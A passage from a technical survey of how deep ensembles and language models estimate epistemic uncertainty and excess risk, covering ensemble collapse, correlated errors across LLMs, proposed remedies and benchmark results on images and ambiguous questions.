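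Young checked this with ensembles of eight small networks. Their disagreement was 0.231 nats early in training and 0.00035 nats after 3,000 times as much training. The early disagreement came from the random initial weights, so it was no more meaningful than the late one. In an ensemble of true posterior samples, half the members would predict 0.9 and half would predict 0.1, and their disagreement would be the correct 0.368 nats. But each of those members would have an expected loss of 1.204 nats, compared with 0.693 for a member that predicts 0.5, so training on log loss removes them.

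No predictor could do better than 0.5 without data from region 1, so the networks' predictions are reasonable. The error is in taking their agreement as a sign that there is nothing left to learn.

The inflation theorem concerns linear models that have more weights than training examples and are trained on noiseless labels. Suppose a model has two weights and its only training input is (1, 0), with label 3. Training moves the first weight to 3 and never changes the second. At the new input (0, 1), the prediction is the second weight's random starting value. If the developer draws starting weights with standard deviation α, the ensemble's variance at this input is α², whatever the true weight is.

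In general, the ensemble's variance at an input x is α² times the squared length of the part of x that lies outside the span of the training inputs. A Bayesian whose prior gives the weights a standard deviation of τ would get the same formula with τ in place of α. The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², and developers usually choose α to make training work well rather than to match τ. In Young's simulations, with 60 weights and 20 examples, the variance of ensembles of 256 models differed from the formula by a median of 1.9 percent.

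In the linear model, the factor (α/τ)² is the same at every input, so under this prior the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly and only the scale is arbitrary. Young's conclusion that the true epistemic uncertainty does not enter into the formula for disagreement in either case is therefore a little too strong for the linear model. The collapse theorem is more damaging, because without disagreement there is no reliable ranking either. Young places real ensembles, which stop training early and have tuned starting weights, somewhere between the two cases.

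### Disagreement shrinks in large models

Averaging networks also reduces the disagreement between them. Suppose that half of all networks predict 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The mutual information among single networks is 0.368 nats. If the developer instead averages random groups of four and compares the groups, the mutual information falls to 0.087 nats. With very large groups it approaches zero, because every group predicts close to 0.5.

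Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, observed this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. He compared them singly, then in pairs, and so on up to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, the mutual information fell on photographs of house numbers, which were unlike anything in the training set. It also became gradually less accurate for detecting these photographs.

Kirsch suggests that something similar happens inside a single large network. A wide layer adds up the outputs of many units, which may work like averaging many smaller models, so two wide networks would behave like two large groups. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the networks became wider, although their accuracy hardly changed. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* had reported the same pattern without explaining it. Kirsch also points to a theory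 of infinitely wide networks in which, under suitable conditions, all random starts lead to the same function. Young's linear model behaves this way when the starting weights are close to zero.

The explanation remains a hypothesis, but Kirsch found some support for it. He searched a single wide, trained network for ten overlapping sub-networks that differed as much as possible while still fitting the training data. Their mutual information was nearly as high as that of an ensemble of separately trained networks. Results on large pretrained image models were mixed. This procedure restores disagreement, but because the search favors sub-networks that differ, the amount of disagreement need not match the excess risk.

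On the digit task, wider ensembles were slightly better at recognizing pictures of clothing as unfamiliar, even though their members disagreed less, giving lower mutual information on both digits and clothing. As with the linear model, mutual information can still rank inputs well when its overall level is wrong, but estimating total excess risk requires the right level.

### A class that every member rejects

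Ensemble members can all make the same confident mistake on a rare class. In *Not All Confusion Is Equal*, Huang and Mayer (2026) studied a detector that identifies aircraft types in satellite images. The detector never chose the ARJ21, which appeared in only 27 training images, as its top answer. Huang and Mayer drew 16 versions of the detector's last layer from an approximate posterior and compared their predictions. The mutual information was 0.084 for the choice between the ARJ21 and the category "other", compared with 0.387 for the choice between the A220 and the A350, two types with plenty of examples that the detector often confused. The versions largely agreed about the ARJ21 because none of them ranked it first.

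When Huang and Mayer showed the detector the ARJ21 images about ten times as often, its average precision for that type on test images (a score from 0 to 1) rose from 0 to 0.139. The mutual information also rose, from 0.084 to 0.101. Disagreement increased as the error shrank because ARJ21 was again a plausible prediction. Average precision stayed at 0 for another type that the detector had never predicted and that was not among the repeated images.

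The 16 versions shared every layer except the last, so separately trained detectors might have disagreed more. Huang and Mayer propose a different warning sign, the posterior variance of a single parameter for each class. This variance had a correlation of 0.997 with one divided by the number of training examples, so counting the examples would have worked about as well.

### Shared errors among separately built language models

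Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Questions with fixed correct answers are a good test of this, because their labels have little noise and almost every wrong answer is avoidable. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. The average was 60 percent among 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33 percent for random choice among the wrong options. It was 42 percent among 349 models on another, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and, where they knew it, architecture.

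Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs, each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A common formula for the effective number of independent judges is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation, which gives 1.4 for these three.

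Wrong reference labels could explain part of this correlation, because accurate judges all appear to err when the label is wrong. If each judge has a measured error rate of 8 percent, and half of those errors come from wrong labels, the correlation would be about 0.48 even if the judges' true errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10 percent of the labels made little difference, but they tested a group of weaker judges, whose own errors far outnumbered the changed labels.

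Random outcomes have an even larger effect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts of 568 real events by three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Each error is the difference between a forecast probability and an outcome of 0 or 1. Three perfect forecasters would give identical probabilities, so their errors would have a correlation of 1 even though their excess risk was zero. The 0.77 correlation mixes shared noise with shared mistakes, so it can't be used to measure either.

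Pairwise correlations also do not determine how often all models fail at once. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent. If all three are fully independent, they are all wrong one time in eight. If the third is wrong exactly when only one of the other two is wrong, they are never all wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and tests 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent.

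Seventeen problems is a small number, and some may have faulty answer keys. Models that are all wrong may also give different wrong answers, and then their disagreement would still be a warning. Cases in which all models agree are harder. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six questions on which four models gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. In two, the answer was right but the grading program had failed to recognize its format. In another, all four gave an energy of 1900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key had the same quantity per gram. The remaining errors came from shared assumptions, such as the same faulty set-up for counting a wheel's revolutions.

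Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, come closest to measuring bias and variance directly. They asked 15 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, to estimate quantities that one can only guess roughly, and collected about 350 answers from each model to each of 529 questions. They measured errors in powers of ten. For the typical model, 90.6 percent of the variance in its errors came from its average error on each question, and only 9.4 percent from differences between its answers to the same question. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent.

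Different models often missed the same questions in the same direction. The correlation between two models' average errors was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7, depending on how the researchers handled extreme values. An audit of the answer key found possible mistakes in 5.5 percent of the questions, too few to explain the correlation.

In the same study, models read each other's answers and revised their own over two further rounds. Their answers ended up 93 percent closer together, but the shared part of their error hardly changed. A developer who measured disagreement after such a debate would find very little and might wrongly conclude that the answers were accurate. Even before the debate, the spread was small compared with the error. The spread could still help rank questions if it were larger where the bias is larger, but the 90.6 percent figure doesn't show whether it is.

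### Comparing the remedies

Developers have several ways to look for shared mistakes, and each works for a different kind.

| Remedy | Shared mistakes it can expose | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| More members of the same kind | None | More computation |
| Varied architectures, data or builders | Those that at least one member avoids | Members that err differently |
| Randomized priors | False agreement where the training data leave the answer open | A prior that allows for the truth |
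| Held-out errors | Overconfidence, and patterns that a second model can learn | Labels for similar inputs |
| Repeated labels | Any error that adds to the average squared loss | Two independent labels per input |

Adding members makes the estimate of the variance more precise but does not reduce the bias. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a matching result for majority votes on yes-or-no questions. As the number of voters grows, the error rate approaches the share of questions on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right 80 percent of the time on 95 percent of the questions and 30 percent of the time on the other 5 percent, the vote's error rate approaches 5 percent. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) finds a similar limit for models whose errors are equally correlated. Retraining with a new seed adds little. When Hossain and colleagues added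 a second version of a judge that differed only in its seed, the effective number of judges rose by 0.11.

Varying the members of an ensemble helps if the variation addresses the cause of their shared mistake. In the 0.9/0.1 example, a second network that also fails to distinguish the two halves adds nothing, but a different type of model might distinguish them. If it predicts 0.9 where the first network predicts 0.5, the mutual information becomes 0.10 nats. The disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong, though only labels can show which.

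Outward differences between language models poorly predict whether they make different mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured shared failures among 38 models on ten benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. Pairs whose answers differed most in meaning scored 0.139, almost the same as the most similar pairs at 0.141. A measure based on how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to two models' texts predicted shared failures better. On that measure, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the least similar scored 0.086, which is still above chance.

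Mixing strong and weak models gives more independence. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, adding five small open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 percent of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. Weak members also inflate the estimate of excess risk by disagreeing with strong ones on questions that the strong ones get right.

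Correlated errors make a majority vote less accurate, but they do less damage to disagreement as a warning that the vote may be wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, so in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong, some model had given the correct answer. A developer could have used the disagreement to flag those questions for review without knowing which model was right.

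**Randomized priors.** Developers can choose starting weights that carry useful information. Young cites 2018 work by Osband and colleagues showing that ensemble members become posterior samples if their starting weights come from the prior and training keeps each member anchored to its own start. In the linear example, this means setting α equal to τ. Members then disagree where the training data do not determine the answer, so the ensemble no longer looks certain there. But the prior determines how much they disagree, and no amount of initial disagreement helps if the model cannot represent the truth, as when it can output only one constant.

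Held-out labels give the first direct evidence of bias. If all members predict 0.1 when the true probability is 0.9, the average held-out loss is 2.083 nats while the entropy of their predictions is 0.325, so the mistake is obvious. Jimenez and colleagues accept that methods such as DEUP, which predict the loss directly, are robust to bias, though they require a second model. If all members predict 0.5, the loss is the same for either label, so the developer has to look for a pattern in the signed errors instead.

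Many shared errors have no simple pattern. The models in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this tendency explained only about 17 percent of the error specific to each question. A linear correction fitted to labeled questions removed the models' overall bias but left the errors on individual questions as large as before.

Collecting two labels for the same input can expose an error that all ensemble members share, even if nobody can find its pattern. Multiplying the final prediction's errors on the two labels, then averaging over inputs, gives the excess squared loss. This works however many members agree, because the calculation uses only the final prediction and the labels. As with any predictor, the average does not show which inputs the ensemble gets wrong.

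### Where none of them works

All five remedies fail on kinds of input that have no labels. As in Young's two-region case, the available data may look the same whichever of two opposite answers is true, so no procedure can be used to distinguish a correct confident prediction from a badly wrong one. A randomized prior or a varied ensemble may give a wide spread of predictions on such inputs. This spread is a sensible warning, but its size reflects the developer's choices and not the actual error.

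Labels that contain the same mistake as the models are just as unhelpful. Suppose the correct label for some group of inputs is always 0, but a common misconception leads 90 percent of annotators to choose 1. An ensemble trained on their labels gives 1 a probability of 0.9. Its held-out loss is 0.325 nats, which equals the entropy of the annotators' labels, and the average product of its errors on pairs of labels is zero. Its excess risk is therefore zero relative to those labels, but its loss on the correct labels is 2.303 nats, all of it avoidable.

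Language models learn mostly from human writing, so they may well share misconceptions with the people who label their data. Spiro found a correlation of 0.87 between the three models' biases by topic and those of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release, but compared only five topics. To detect such mistakes, a developer needs labels from a source that does not share them, such as a measurement, a formal proof or the later outcome of a forecast.

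## How the estimates perform in tests on images and language

Testing an estimate of excess risk requires a reference value for how much of the loss is noise, which ordinary test labels do not provide. Where researchers have found such a value for real images and text, the estimates have mostly performed poorly. Estimates of noise and excess risk tend to rise and fall together, and estimates that work on questions with one right answer are often little better than chance on questions with several.

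### Reference values for the noise

Synthetic data provide an exact reference for checking the estimates, because whoever generates the labels chooses their probabilities. Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods on such data, but generated noise may be simpler than the noise in real data.

For photographs, the usual reference is disagreement among human annotators. If 40 of 50 people call an image a cat and 10 call it a dog, the entropy of their votes is 0.500 nats. With only a few votes per image, the entropy is too low on average. Using the votes as a reference also means accepting any misconception the annotators share as the truth.

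Researchers can test a method on questions with a single correct answer, where the noise is zero and the whole loss is excess risk. An estimate of total loss then does as well as an estimate of excess risk, so these questions cannot show whether the method separates excess risk from noise.

Free text has too many possible continuations for a panel of annotators to cover. Some researchers instead treat a stronger language model's probabilities as the true ones, and others count how often each answer appears in a large body of text. Real outcomes are less useful. For example, *Evaluating Language Models as Risk Scores* describes software that turns US Census data into prediction questions with uncertain answers. Each person has only one recorded outcome, so researchers can use the questions to measure a model's loss but not the noise.

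When the true excess risk is unknown, researchers use a proxy, most often whether the epistemic estimate is higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. But excess risk can be low on an unfamiliar input if the model generalizes well, and high on a familiar one if the model missed a pattern. DEUP, for example, ranked losses on house numbers better than an ensemble did, but was no better than the ensemble at telling house numbers from the training images. The test of pair prediction on CIFAR-10H was more direct, because many labels per image made it possible to measure the average excess squared loss itself.

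### A benchmark of 19 methods on images

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested whether existing methods give separate estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty. They reimplemented 19 methods and scored them on 13 tasks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a set of photographs in 1,000 classes). Twelve of the methods, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential networks, produce a second-order distribution. The uncertainty in this distribution splits in the usual way into an average entropy, which estimates the noise, and a mutual information, which estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

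On ImageNet, the rank correlation between these two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. A different split, based on Bregman divergences, gave similar results. Artificially adding epistemic uncertainty to the dataset did not lower the correlations much.

Some correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates is expected, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and models therefore know less about them. To estimate how much is unavoidable, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the methods' epistemic estimates with the entropy of human labels and found correlations of at most 0.45. They conclude that the formulas cause the rest.

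The true correlation between noise and ignorance on ImageNet may be higher than 0.45, because errors in the human labels would weaken every correlation with them. Even the methods' best estimates of noise mostly had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.46 with these labels. Still, some epistemic estimates tracked human disagreement about as well as estimates designed to track it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they measure something else.

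The Mahalanobis method and the uncertainty of an ordinary network were the one pair of nearly unrelated estimates in the benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.15. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. It was the best at detecting artificially corrupted photographs and had no correlation with human disagreement. Mucsányi and colleagues see nearly unrelated pairs like this one as a promising direction.

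However, the Mahalanobis method was trained on corruptions of the same strength as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the corruptions were one step stronger. It also did not separate correct from incorrect predictions on ordinary photographs, although the baseline network misclassified about a fifth of them. Random numbers would also have a low correlation with noise, so a low correlation is not enough to make a measure a good estimate of excess risk.

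Mutual information was often not the best way to detect corrupted images either. One method, a network with several output layers, performed only as well as an ordinary network when it used the two parts of the standard split instead of the best available summaries.

The benchmark provides little evidence about DEUP. It included a loss predictor, but without a validation set, so the predictor presumably learned from losses on training images, a practice Lahlou and colleagues had criticized. None of the main tasks scored excess risk either. They covered human disagreement, the detection of corrupted images, and the prediction of errors, which reflect both noise and excess risk.

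### Why the two estimates move together

A short calculation shows how a strong correlation can arise even when the networks' disagreement has nothing to do with noise. For labels with two values, a network first computes the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and then converts them to a probability p. Suppose the log-odds of different ensemble members vary with a small standard deviation s, which is the same for every input. A change of s in the log-odds changes the probability by about p(1 − p)s, so the variance of the predicted probability is

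V ≈ p²(1 − p)²s²

Jain and Bates's approximation for the mutual information, V/(2p(1 − p)), then gives

mutual information ≈ s²p(1 − p)/2

Mutual information is largest at p = 0.5 and falls as p approaches 0 or 1, as the entropy does. If the spread of the networks' log-odds, s, is the same for every input, the two estimates therefore rank all inputs in the same order. Their rank correlation falls below 1 only if s differs between inputs. With s = 0.5 throughout, the mutual information is about 0.031 nats at a probability of 0.5, 0.011 at 0.9 and 0.001 at 0.99, although the log-odds vary equally at all three.

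Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found another cause, which applies only to finite ensembles. If every member is completely certain of its answer, the noise estimate is zero and the mutual information depends only on how many members chose each label. With five members and two labels, the mutual information can only be 0 nats (a five-to-none split), 0.500 nats (four to one) or 0.673 nats (three to two).

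Similar gaps exist when the noise estimate is slightly above zero. For two labels, Christensen and colleagues prove that the noise estimate is lowest for a given total uncertainty when at most one ensemble member is uncertain. Suppose an ensemble's average prediction gives one of two labels a probability of 0.02, for a total uncertainty of 0.098 nats. The table shows the most of this total that can count as epistemic.

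| Ensemble members | Lowest possible noise estimate (nats) | Highest possible mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.098 |

When a small ensemble is nearly certain overall, most of its remaining uncertainty must therefore be counted as noise, whatever the real cause. This helps explain why disagreement shrinks in ensembles of large networks, which tend to be more confident. In ensembles of image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters, the mutual information fell to about 20 percent of the total uncertainty for the largest networks, though adding members raised that share.

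Christensen and colleagues say that these limits partly explain the correlation between the two estimates, but do not say how much of it the limits explain. The impossible values all lie where the noise estimate is at most ln(2)/N for an ensemble of N members. This bound is 0.139 nats for five members and 0.069 nats for ten. For more than two labels, the exact boundary is still a conjecture.

The limits probably account for only a small part of the correlation. The log-odds calculation gives a perfect rank correlation even for an infinite ensemble, which has no impossible values. Christensen and colleagues checked how often the noise estimate was better than mutual information at detecting classes left out of training. They found no clear trend as they added members, although the range of impossible values shrank. This is weak evidence, because the check did not measure rank correlation.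 The limits may account for more of the correlation on some datasets than on others, because networks are nearly certain about many images and those images lie close to the boundary of the possible values.

*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* tested estimates without a reference for the noise by checking whether epistemic uncertainty falls as the training set grows and rises as the model becomes more flexible. On several standard datasets, the estimates failed these checks and sometimes showed the opposite trends. The paper attributes the failures to poor approximations of the posterior, not to mutual information itself. Young's two-region case shows that even a correct estimate does not always fall with more data, so a failed check does not prove that an estimate is wrong.

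### Predicting when a larger language model will be confident

Language models predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", there is essentially one correct continuation, so a model that hesitates lacks knowledge. After "Vänern is", many continuations are reasonable. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tested whether a model's internal activations distinguish these cases. (Ahdritz was also the first author of the work on higher-order calibration.)

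A larger model served as the reference. If a small model was uncertain about the next token and the larger one was nearly sure, the small model's uncertainty counted as epistemic. If both were uncertain, it counted as noise. A probe, which is a simple classifier that receives the small model's activations, was then trained to predict each token's class. Its input did not include the larger model's output.

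The small and large models' entropies are strongly correlated, so a probe could score well just by repeating the small model's uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues prevented this by using only tokens where the small model's entropy fell in a narrow band, such as 2 to 3 bits, which is equivalent to choosing among four to eight equally likely tokens. They also balanced the two classes and matched them on the preceding token. The Wikipedia articles they used for the LLaMA models were newer than those models' training data, so the larger model could not have memorized them.

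The table gives the AUROC of linear probes trained on Wikipedia text and tested on four kinds of text.

| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Code | European Parliament | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 and 30 billion parameters | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA, 7 and 65 billion parameters | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia, 1.4 and 12 billion parameters | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

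A threshold on the small LLaMA model's entropy scored only 0.54 on Wikipedia. The probes transferred to code and parliamentary debates, which suggests that they did not rely only on word patterns specific to Wikipedia.

These scores come from an easier version of the task, which left out tokens on which the larger model was moderately uncertain. A practical system would have to classify those tokens too. Including them lowered accuracy for the pair of models with 7 and 65 billion parameters from about 85 percent to about 75 percent.

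Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no larger model. They showed the small model a prompt and one of its own candidate answers, then repeated the prompt. They expected the model to copy that answer if it lacked knowledge and to ignore it if the choice was truly open. The method had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 for the smallest LLaMA model but was close to chance for the Pythia models.

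A calibrated model that gives four tokens equal probability has the same average loss whether all four are equally likely or only one is right and the model does not know which. An error predictor would miss the difference between these two cases, but the probes can detect it because the larger model's entropy differs between them.

The larger model's errors limit the conclusion. If neither model knows who founded an obscure village, both are uncertain about the name, and the test counts the small model's ignorance as noise. A probe that correctly recognized this ignorance would score worse. If the larger model is confidently wrong, the test may count real noise as ignorance. The scores therefore show how well a probe predicts the difference between the two models, not the small model's distance from the truth. Models from one family share training data and probably many gaps, as the work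 on correlated errors suggests, so the larger model is least reliable as a reference on the questions where a warning would be most valuable.

The test also compares only how spread out the two predictions are. Two models can be equally uncertain but favor different tokens. In that case, the small model may have a large excess risk that the test counts as noise.

### Questions with several correct answers

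Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested estimates against excess log loss itself. They used questions with several correct answers and assigned each answer a reference probability by counting how often English Wikipedia mentions it in the relevant context. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, giving reference probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The two resulting datasets, MAQA∗ and AmbigQA∗, contain 468 and 2,553 questions.

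They sampled answers from each language model and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the true epistemic uncertainty to be the KL divergence from the reference probabilities to the model's, which is the model's excess risk under log loss.

They also explain why earlier tests were so favorable. If a question has only one correct answer, the excess log loss is −ln q, where q is the probability the model assigns to that answer. A model that spreads its probability widely cannot assign a high probability to any answer, so high entropy guarantees a high excess. Low entropy usually means a low excess if the model is right most of the time. With several correct answers, neither rule holds. The table compares two possible predictions for the fire triangle.

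| Probabilities for heat, fuel and oxygen | Entropy | Excess if only heat were correct | Excess under the Wikipedia counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.88 |

The prediction with the higher entropy has the higher excess risk in one case and the lower in the other, so no formula that uses only the model's prediction can be right in both.

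Mutual information has the same weakness. If three models are each certain of a different component, their mutual information is at its maximum, but their average prediction is almost perfect under the Wikipedia counts. This does not contradict the Bayesian result that mutual information equals the expected excess risk, because that result applies only when the truth is a draw from the ensemble.

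Tomov and colleagues tested three language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). Each score below is the probability that an estimate correctly orders two questions by their excess risk, so random guessing would score 0.5. Each TriviaQA question has a single reference answer.

| Estimate | TriviaQA | AmbigQA∗ | MAQA∗ |
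|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of answers grouped by meaning | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Probability of the likeliest response | 0.69–0.79 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.49–0.56 |
| Effect of showing the model earlier answers | 0.69–0.90 | 0.56–0.66 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Small network reading the model's activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Mutual information among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |

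Mutual information's score fell the most, from the best average on TriviaQA to chance on MAQA∗. On the most ambiguous questions, many estimates did worse than chance, because a confident prediction on these questions usually means the model has ignored some of the correct answers.

The small networks that take activations as input are the closest method here to DEUP with a perfect noise estimate, because Tomov and colleagues trained them to predict the excess risk itself. Their modest scores suggest that removing the noise from the training target is not enough, but they had little training data because MAQA∗ has only a few hundred questions.

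*MAQA* (2024), which introduced the original version of the questions, without answer probabilities, also found a larger drop on its own world-knowledge questions than on AmbigQA. The paper suggests that most AmbigQA questions call for a single answer even when their wording is ambiguous.

The test's main weakness is that it treats the frequencies of answers in Wikipedia as the truth. A model that always answers "heat" to a question about the fire triangle is always right, but its excess log loss is very high because it does not reproduce how often Wikipedia mentions fuel and oxygen. Its excess would be zero if the loss counted only false answers. Instruction tuning may well encourage such behavior, so part of the measured excess may not matter to users. The results show that the estimates fail to track a model's distance from these frequencies, which are the right target for predicting text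 but a questionable one for answering questions.

Under that definition, the reference seems fairly stable. Counts from another large collection of text gave similar probabilities, and models had lower excess risk on questions whose answers appear more often. But Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that a language model with unlimited data would converge to these frequencies.

### Using ambiguity to predict errors

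If ambiguity makes uncertainty measures misleading, giving an error predictor information about which questions are ambiguous should improve its predictions. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested this with six uncertainty measures in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. In one version, they trained separate error predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions and weighted their outputs by the estimated probability that a question was ambiguous. They scored each method by how much rejecting the answers with the highest predicted risk improved accuracy. On this scale, random rejection scores 0 and rejecting every wrong answer first scores 1.

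The table gives results for Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters. Mutual information here measures how much a model's later answers depend on its earlier ones.

| Dataset and measure | No ambiguity signal | Predicted ambiguity | Reference ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, entropy of meanings | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, all six measures | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
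| TriviaQA, entropy of meanings | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, mutual information | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| TriviaQA, all six measures | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The gains are large when the error predictor uses some of the measures alone, but small when it already uses all six. Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that ambiguity helps to predict errors, and suggest that predicted probabilities often work better than the reference labels because the probabilities are continuous.

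Much of the gain that the predicted labels gave mutual information on TriviaQA may have little to do with ambiguity. They raised its score from 0.204 to 0.568, while the reference labels did not help at all. The ambiguity classifier had an AUROC of only about 0.62 on this dataset, and its output probably contained other information about whether the answer was right.

The reference labels for TriviaQA are also doubtful. Staliūnaitė and colleagues say that about 16 percent of its questions are ambiguous, but their accuracy figures imply that the language model they used as annotator marked nearly half as ambiguous. The reference labels for AmbigQA come from people, and they did improve the combined predictor, by 0.02. Gains were much larger on a third dataset, but its test set had only 100 questions, all yes-or-no. Both answers counted as correct for the ambiguous questions, so the ambiguity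 label almost determined whether an answer was marked correct.

This test measures how well the estimates predict total error. Any listed answer counts as correct, so a perfect model would make almost no mistakes, and nearly all of the measured error is avoidable. Predicting that error well is useful but does not require separating excess risk from noise.

### Estimating noise without answers

Other methods estimate the noise in a question by writing several clarifications of it, having a model answer each one, and measuring how much the answers differ. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that generating the answers takes extra computation and that the answers can mislead. Someone who asks when *The Office* ended may mean the American or the British series. If the model knows only the American date and gives it in both cases, the answers agree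 and the estimate doesn't include the ambiguity. If the model gives different guesses for two wordings of the same clarification, the estimate wrongly counts the difference as ambiguity.

Nahum and colleagues therefore leave out the answers. A language model writes the clarifications, and the method groups those with the same meaning, so that each group is one interpretation. The noise estimate is the entropy of the distribution over groups, which is 0.693 nats for two equally frequent interpretations. A language model can also assign each interpretation a probability based on its plausibility, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would lower the estimate to 0.325 nats.

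On three benchmarks of ambiguous questions about facts, images and databases, the new method detected ambiguity with an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers. It produced 4 to 26 times less text, and its estimates were much less correlated with epistemic uncertainty. The gain in AUROC is small and both scores are modest, so the reduction in text is the stronger argument for the new method.

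The benchmark checks only whether a question is ambiguous, which is a proxy for the amount of noise. The entropy of the interpretations can also be too high to use as the noise when calculating excess risk. Nahum and colleagues mention that the tallest building in the world may be the same whether one measures to the highest occupied floor or to the tip. The question then has two interpretations but only one answer, so there is no noise. The specification uncertainty in Vashurin and colleagues' three-part split cannot exceed the entropy of the interpretations, and equals it only if each possible answer fits only one interpretation. The method also leaves out noise that remains once a question is clear, such as the choice among the three components of the fire triangle.

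### Grouping loss and the cost of wrong decisions

A different line of work estimates excess risk from a model's signed errors. Under squared loss, excess risk has two parts. The calibration loss comes from predictions that are wrong on average. The grouping loss, the subject of *Beyond calibration* (2022), comes from giving the same prediction to inputs with different true probabilities. Suppose a model predicts 0.7 for every input, and label 1 has probability 0.9 for half of them and 0.3 for the other half. The average true probability is 0.6, so the calibration loss is (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. The grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities, 0.09, so the excess risk is 0.10.

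A researcher can use held-out labels to estimate part of the grouping loss. After correcting the prediction to 0.6, the researcher divides the inputs into groups, averages the signed error in each group, and takes the mean of the squared averages. If the groups match the two halves, the errors average 0.3 and −0.3, and the result is 0.09. If each group mixes the halves, the result is lower. With enough data, no division into groups gives more than the true grouping loss.

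In small groups, random variation in the labels inflates the estimated grouping loss. If every label is a fair coin flip and each group has 25 labels, the squared average error has an expected value of 0.01, even though the grouping loss is zero. *Beyond calibration* corrects for this bias and treats the result as a lower bound on the grouping loss. It found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language models, especially on data that differed from their training data.

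*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) develops estimators that use data more efficiently and approach the true grouping loss as the data grow without limit. With a finite dataset, a low estimate does not prove that the grouping loss is low, because, by Barber's argument, a pattern can always be too fine for the dataset to reveal. The paper's earlier abstract described the estimators as lower bounds, which is the safer way to read them in practice.

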